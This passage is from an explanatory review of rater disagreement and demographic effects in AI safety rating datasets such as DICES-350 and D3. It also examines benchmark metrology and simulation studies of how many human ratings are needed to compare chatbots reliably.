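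The agreement columns matter more than the index. Alpha is below 0.24 in every group. If background decided how people judge safety, members of a group would mostly agree with one another and alpha would be close to 1. White men disagree with other White men almost as much as they disagree with everyone else. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also reports low agreement on AI-generated images, with an alpha of 0.24 among raters from 30 demographic groups.

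Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a set of social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness, and found firmer results for geography. The indices for North America (1.307), Western Europe (1.222) and sub-Saharan Africa (1.361) all remained significant after the correction. D3 has hundreds of raters per region, enough to detect differences that would be missed in DICES-350, but agreement within these regions was below 0.15.

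### How much do groups explain?

Critics of demographic sampling can use these numbers to argue that group membership explains little about how an individual rates, and later work mostly supports them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak, probably because judging harm is complicated. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined the DICES answers about bias and found that most conversations did not split raters into opposing camps. They also compared how divided each demographic group was with how divided random groups of the same size would be, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference. In DICES-350, only Black raters (−0.043) and Asian raters (0.066) differed significantly from zero. They correctly conclude that ethnicity is the strongest demographic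 factor in the dataset, but the effects are tiny.

Other datasets give similar results. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites Deng and colleagues' analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education accounted for only a limited part of the variation among raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexist tweets, attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and random error together, though ethnicity still had a significant effect. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that language models usually predict a person's ratings better when they can learn from that rater's identity than when they know only the rater's demographics.

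The size of the demographic effect is unclear from Homan and colleagues' figures. Their model without demographics accounts for about 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding demographics raises this to 60.4%. The 1.6-point increase underestimates the effect, because the simpler model already includes each rater's general strictness, which reflects any average effect of background. They also report that the group factors alone account for 28.1%. This overestimates the effect, because it includes the phase of data collection, which made more difference than any demographic factor.

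The best reply is that an average over hundreds of conversations can hide large differences on a few. The conversation about lynching divided Black and White raters sharply, yet race alone had no clear effect in Homan and colleagues' models, which mostly estimate one average effect per group. If Black raters are stricter about lynching and more lenient about something else, the two differences cancel out. Prabhakaran and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people's ratings of the same conversation, as do Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos. Both teams still found only small effects, so such sharp divisions must be rare in DICES, though rare cases can matter a great deal in safety work.

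In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model can replace a human rater. They repeatedly draw a small panel of human ratings for each item, swap one for the model's rating, and check that disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. They warn that a model can pass on panels from the whole pool without matching the views of a smaller group, and they suggest running the test separately within each group when that matters. However, they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and by Prabhakaran and colleagues' figures most racial groups in DICES-350 fall below that.

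Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. On this evidence, demographics are a poor stand-in for any one person's views. Recruiting widely makes sense because someone in the pool may notice what others miss, but a few members of a group can't be assumed to speak for the rest.

### Many opinions or one policy

Another objection is that a safety team may not want raters' opinions at all. Röttger and colleagues call labelling descriptive when raters give their own views and prescriptive when they apply one written policy. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement means that a rater misread the policy or the policy is unclear. A company that has decided its chatbot must not endorse brands needs prescriptive labels, because raters' opinions of the brands are irrelevant to that rule.

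Aroyo and colleagues present DICES as a record of diverse opinions, but for several of the questions, raters had to judge whether the chatbot broke a specific rule. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about how to read the rules.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate these causes in DICES-350. They listed safety-related features of a conversation, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject, and had a language model mark which ones each conversation contained. For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is" to predict the rater's labels. They did the same for the experts' labels and looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's set.

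Some raters misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the chatbot replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the last reply. This mistake makes the crowd stricter, so it cannot explain why the experts found more conversations unsafe, and the gap might be wider without it. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the policy was unclear on both points.

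Oesterling and colleagues also report differences in values between groups. In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly, then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. But here too the chatbot is changing the subject, which the researchers elsewhere treat as a gap in the policy. They admit that unclear policy and differing values are hard to separate as causes of disagreement, because making a policy clearer often means choosing between values. Their method also needs more testing on people, since they checked its accuracy mainly on labels from language models.

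A team can use both kinds of labelling in sequence. It first collects opinions to find out where its policy is unclear or unpopular, then decides what the rule should be and asks raters to apply it.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Welty did coauthor a safety benchmark, version 0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from the industry group MLCommons (2024). According to the abstract on Welty's Google Research page, it covers one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The user may be typical, malicious or vulnerable. Welty and his coauthors define 13 categories of hazard and test seven of them with 43,090 prompts generated from templates. They ran the benchmark on more than a dozen openly available models, but warn against using this version to assess whether a system is safe.

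An automated classifier, Llama Guard, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe answers determines a grade on a five-level scale from high to low risk. The grade doesn't account for human disagreement, so an answer labelled unsafe counts the same whether people would split evenly on it or all call it unsafe. Aroyo and Welty had criticised this kind of scoring in 2015.

MLCommons replaced this version with a benchmark called AILuminate. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a newer project, takes more account of differences between people. Aroyo is an author, but Welty is not. The project collected 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries, each pairing a short text with an image. In one example, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a gift. Giving a clock is harmless in most places but taboo in Chinese culture, where the phrase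 for it sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Raters therefore judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

Three local raters assess each answer in a sample. The researchers use the majority vote as the label but also keep the individual ratings. This design preserves disagreement between countries, where Prabhakaran and colleagues found the clearest group differences. The label still hides disagreement within a country, and three raters are too few to estimate the size of a dissenting minority.

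## Measurement theory and simulation: how many ratings a test needs

Safety teams often use ratings to compare systems, for example to check whether a new version of a chatbot is safer than the old one. The number of ratings they need depends on how small a difference they want to detect. Aroyo and Welty's earlier minimum of 15 raters does not determine that number, because it is only the point at which the overall spread of labels stopped changing. Since 2019, Welty has worked on how to compare systems using ratings.

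### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) applies metrology, the science of measurement, to benchmarks, the standard test sets used to measure AI systems. Scientists who report a length also report their instrument's precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). AI researchers rarely report either for their benchmarks.

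The paper's example is WS353, a word-similarity benchmark cited more than 1,500 times. It contains 353 pairs of words, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by 13 to 16 people. Researchers usually score a system by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the system puts the pairs in the same order as the average human ratings do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Krippendorff's alpha for the raters is 0.59, close to the 0.6 that linguists commonly require. Even so, the ratings of a typical pair have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. "Precedent" and "antecedent" average 6.04, but some raters gave the pair 9.5 and others 0.

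To find the resolution, Welty and colleagues showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. Over 200 such comparisons, the answers matched the order in WS353 about 75% of the time. The match rose to 95% when they counted only comparisons where the WS353 averages differed by at least 1.8 points. Welty and colleagues report that less than half of the differences in WS353 are that large, but their counts (33,359 of 61,425) come to 54%. By those counts, the other 46% are too small to trust at the 95% level.

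Welty and colleagues then re-examined four systems that earlier researchers had ranked with WS353. They also collected two new sets of ratings for the same word pairs:

| System | Original ratings | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 |

Welty and colleagues scored the four systems against each original rater separately, and a system's score varied by about 0.4 from one rater to another. They also compared the systems two at a time and calculated a p-value for each comparison. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems did not really differ. The p-values ranged from 0.19 to 0.72, all above the usual cutoff for significance, 0.05. They concluded that WS353 cannot distinguish the four systems.

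This conclusion is too strong. Their test statistics match an unpaired test, which ignores that the same raters scored every system. Some raters correlate poorly with all four systems, and a paired test would remove that shared variation. The reruns also count against the conclusion, because both put the systems in the same order as the original. If noise from the raters made every order equally likely, that would happen only once in 576 tries. The order could still change with different words, and it does depend on the metric. When Welty and colleagues compared the distances between word pairs instead of their ranks, CLEAR beat CLEAR+TSA.

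The systems' scores are much less stable than their ranking. The weakest system scored higher on the original ratings than the strongest did on the second rerun, so scores from different sets of ratings aren't comparable.

The first rerun also provides some data on the seventh myth in the 2015 essay, that labels stay valid. The average similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, while "king" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23. The raters were different people, so time may not be the only cause, but many of the largest changes involved famous names.

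*Metrology for AI* also takes a more careful position on truth than the 2015 essay, which called it "entirely relative" outside mathematics. In metrology, the true value is the result a perfect measurement would give, and the paper calls it unknowable. This is a weaker claim than saying that no truth exists, because something can be true even if nobody can know it. For WS353, Welty and colleagues go further and say that word similarity has no true value, except when a word is paired with itself. That is plausible for similarity, though not for medical facts. Since they cannot compare ratings with a true value, they propose to assess validity, the extent to which scores represent what they are supposed to measure.

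Aroyo and Paritosh developed similar ideas into an agenda they call data excellence. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI developers should test data as rigorously as software engineers test code, and that datasets should be maintainable over time, reliable (another collection would give similar results), valid, and faithful to the real world. Welty contributed to this agenda but did not lead it. Welty served on the programme committee of a 2019 workshop that the paper lists as a forerunner, and the abstract of *Data Excellence*, a related Google Research publication, cites Welty's 2019 work on the limitations of benchmarks. Welty is not an author of *Data Excellence for AI* or one of the four organisers named on the Data Excellence Workshop's page, *DEW2020* (2020).

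### A simulator with a known answer

A comparison of two models involves three sets of answers: the human ratings and the output of each model. All three can change if someone repeats the test. Researchers also don't know how much two real models differ, so they cannot check whether a test gave the right result. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, a paper that Aroyo and Welty co-wrote, solve this problem with a simulator in which they set the difference themselves. It is now available as the Variance Estimation Toolkit, or VET. It works as follows:

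1. For each of N items, draw an average rating and a spread, then draw K human ratings from a bell curve with that average and spread.
2. Draw K answers for model A from the same curve, so that A imitates the human raters perfectly.
3. Draw K answers for model B after shifting the item's average by a random amount between −ε and ε.
4. Score both models against the human ratings and record the difference.
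5. Repeat this many times, then do it again with the answers of A and B mixed together, so that the two models no longer really differ.

The p-value is the share of differences from the mixed runs that are at least as large as those from the unmixed runs. A is better by design, so a good test should give a p-value close to zero once it has enough data.

Wein and colleagues used this to study test sets with 1,000 items and five ratings per item. They compared the p-value a researcher would calculate from one such set with the p-value from the full simulation. When ε was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best estimate using all five ratings was off by 0.002, while the best estimate using only the first rating was off by 0.063, more than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On data fitted to real toxicity ratings, the errors were 0.001 and 0.035, respectively. This supports Welty's view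 that disagreement is useful, because the variation among raters helped the researchers judge how far to trust a comparison.

### Why the metric matters

Suppose that 60% of raters call a chatbot's reply safe and 40% call it unsafe. One model gives the same 60–40 split when researchers ask it many times, while another gives 90–10. The plurality vote is "safe" in all three cases, so both models score full marks for accuracy. Total variation, a metric that adds up the absolute differences from the human shares, separates them:

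First model: |0.6 − 0.6| + |0.4 − 0.4| = 0

Second model: |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6

Some statisticians halve this sum, but Welty's co-authored work does not. For a whole test set, one averages the result over the items.

Total variation needs many ratings per item, because a single rating can only give shares of 0% or 100%. With one human rating and one answer from each model, the first model agrees with the human 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and the second 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A test with K = 1 would therefore score the model that exaggerates the majority view higher on either metric.

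### More items or more raters?

Every extra rating can go to a new item or to one that already has ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues, including Welty, studied this choice by fitting the simulator to seven datasets, most of them about offensive or hateful text. One of their metrics was mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean answer and the human mean.

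They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item. On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings on fewer items usually helped, up to 100 ratings per item, the highest number in their tables.

Smaller differences between the models took many more ratings to detect. For the Toxicity dataset, a collection of social media comments, the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error was 500 ratings when the difference (ε) was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. This roughly fits the statistical rule that detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data. For a set of tweets about Brexit, detecting a difference of 0.1 required 100,000 ratings, about 15 times as many as the dataset contains.

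K is also the number of answers the simulator draws per item from each model. Some of the benefit of a higher K may therefore come from asking the models more often, which is cheap. Homan and colleagues increase the human ratings and the model answers together, so their results do not show how much the extra human ratings contribute.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, again with Welty as a co-author, extended the simulator to categories such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They fitted it to five datasets and tried total budgets (N × K) from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with K from 1 to 500. To make model B worse, they mixed the human response distribution for each item with a random one:

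B's shares = (1 − ε) × human shares + ε × random shares

With ε at 0.3, these were the smallest budgets that gave a significant result:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| D3 | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

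The K in brackets gave the lowest p-value at that budget, so a smaller K might also have been enough. Accuracy mostly did best with one or two ratings per item. As K grows, the plurality votes of both models settle on the most common human answer, so the gap between A and B shrinks. Total variation did best with many ratings per item because more ratings give better estimates of the shares.

Dividing each test's budget by K gives its number of items, which is sometimes very small. The DICES test for total variation has about six conversations, and the one for question 3 of the job tweets has a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same fitted distribution, but a real safety test with six conversations would miss most kinds of harm.

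The best K also depends on the statistic. Pandita and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals too, which give a range of plausible values for the difference between the models. For total variation, the intervals were usually narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item, and with seven on DICES. A team that wants a precise estimate of the difference would therefore choose a much lower K than a team that wants a low p-value.

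### Testing Google's advice

In March 2026, Korn and Welty turned this research into advice in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research blog. They write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can give highly reproducible results if the developer balances items and raters to suit the metric. They recommend more items for measuring accuracy and more raters for capturing the full range of opinion. The post gives 100 to 50,000 as the number of items tested, but in *Forest vs Tree* that is the range of total ratings.

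Korn and Welty use "reproducible" to mean that the simulated p-value is below 0.05. That p-value is an average over many runs, so a single run can give a higher or lower value. If the differences in the mixed and unmixed runs follow bell curves of equal width, an average of exactly 0.05 means that about 75% of single tests would be significant and about 25% would miss a real difference.

The earlier simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters usually judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real ratings in ways that keep track of who gave them, which allows a stricter check of the advice. For DICES-350, where everyone rated every conversation, they drew one set of raters for all the items. For Toxicity,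 where the same raters labelled a batch of 20 comments, they drew whole batches first. They compared both methods with one that drew raters separately for each item.

To make model B worse, they randomly changed a fraction ε of its ratings. At ε = 0.3, the smallest sufficient budgets were:

| Dataset | Raters tracked across items? | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | No | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 40) |
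| DICES-350 | Yes | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| D3 | No | 10,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Toxicity | No | 500 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 9) |
| Toxicity | Yes, by batch | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 20) |

Mean absolute error here compares the shares of each label, much as total variation does. The advice holds for this metric: 1,000 ratings were enough in every row, and nine or more ratings per item worked best. It fails for accuracy, where DICES needed five times the suggested number of ratings and D3 needed ten times. On both datasets, accuracy also did best with many raters per item, although Korn and Welty recommend adding items instead. On Toxicity, one rating per item was enough, but the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 once the researchers modelled the batches. A strict group of raters affects all 20 comments in its batch, so a test needs more batches to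 average this out.

Smaller differences between the models are even harder to detect. At ε = 0.2 with raters tracked, DICES needed 2,500 ratings to reach significance with mean absolute error, and accuracy did not reach significance even with 50,000.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring raters' behaviour across items makes p-values too low. The DICES figures support this, since tracking raters raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. But the budget was 5,000 ratings with or without tracking, so tracking does not explain why *Forest vs Tree* needed only 1,000 for the same dataset and metric. The two papers simulate ratings differently, and the same ε can damage model B more in one than in the other. The random shares in *Forest vs Tree* often heavily favour one label, which is more likely to change an item's plurality vote than scattered changes to single ratings. A developer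 who looks up a budget in either paper cannot tell which kind of noise resembles a real model's errors.

The result that one rating per item is enough on Toxicity is also doubtful. Each comment in that dataset has only five raters, so a simulated panel of 20 consists of the same five people drawn repeatedly. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for Toxicity, and they suggest the small number of raters may explain the Toxicity result. If so, the result is weak evidence about toxicity ratings in general.

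### What simulated tests leave out

In all of these simulations, model A matches the human response distribution perfectly. In practice, developers compare two imperfect models, which may be wrong about different items, and the papers do not test how many ratings that takes. Pandita and colleagues also could not afford to collect new ratings to check their recommendations.

Model B's errors are also artificial. They are random, whereas a real model may consistently miss one kind of harm or exaggerate the majority view. In the 60–40 example, accuracy with K = 1 ranks the exaggerating model above a perfect one, yet K = 1 gave the best results for accuracy on DICES and Toxicity in *Forest vs Tree*. A method that works well when errors are random can still lead to the wrong choice of model when they follow a pattern.

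The recommended budgets also apply to the rater pool as a whole, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. A random panel of 40 raters from DICES-350 may be enough to compare two models on overall opinion, but it would include only about nine Black raters, which gives a rough estimate of what Black raters think of any one conversation.

Finally, a significant result can come from an invalid test. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates only sampling error, the chance variation in which items and ratings end up in the test. It does not detect a biased sample or a misunderstood question. Some DICES raters, for example, judged the user instead of the chatbot's last reply. Collecting more ratings from people who make this mistake would lower the p-value, and a model that makes the same mistake would score better.
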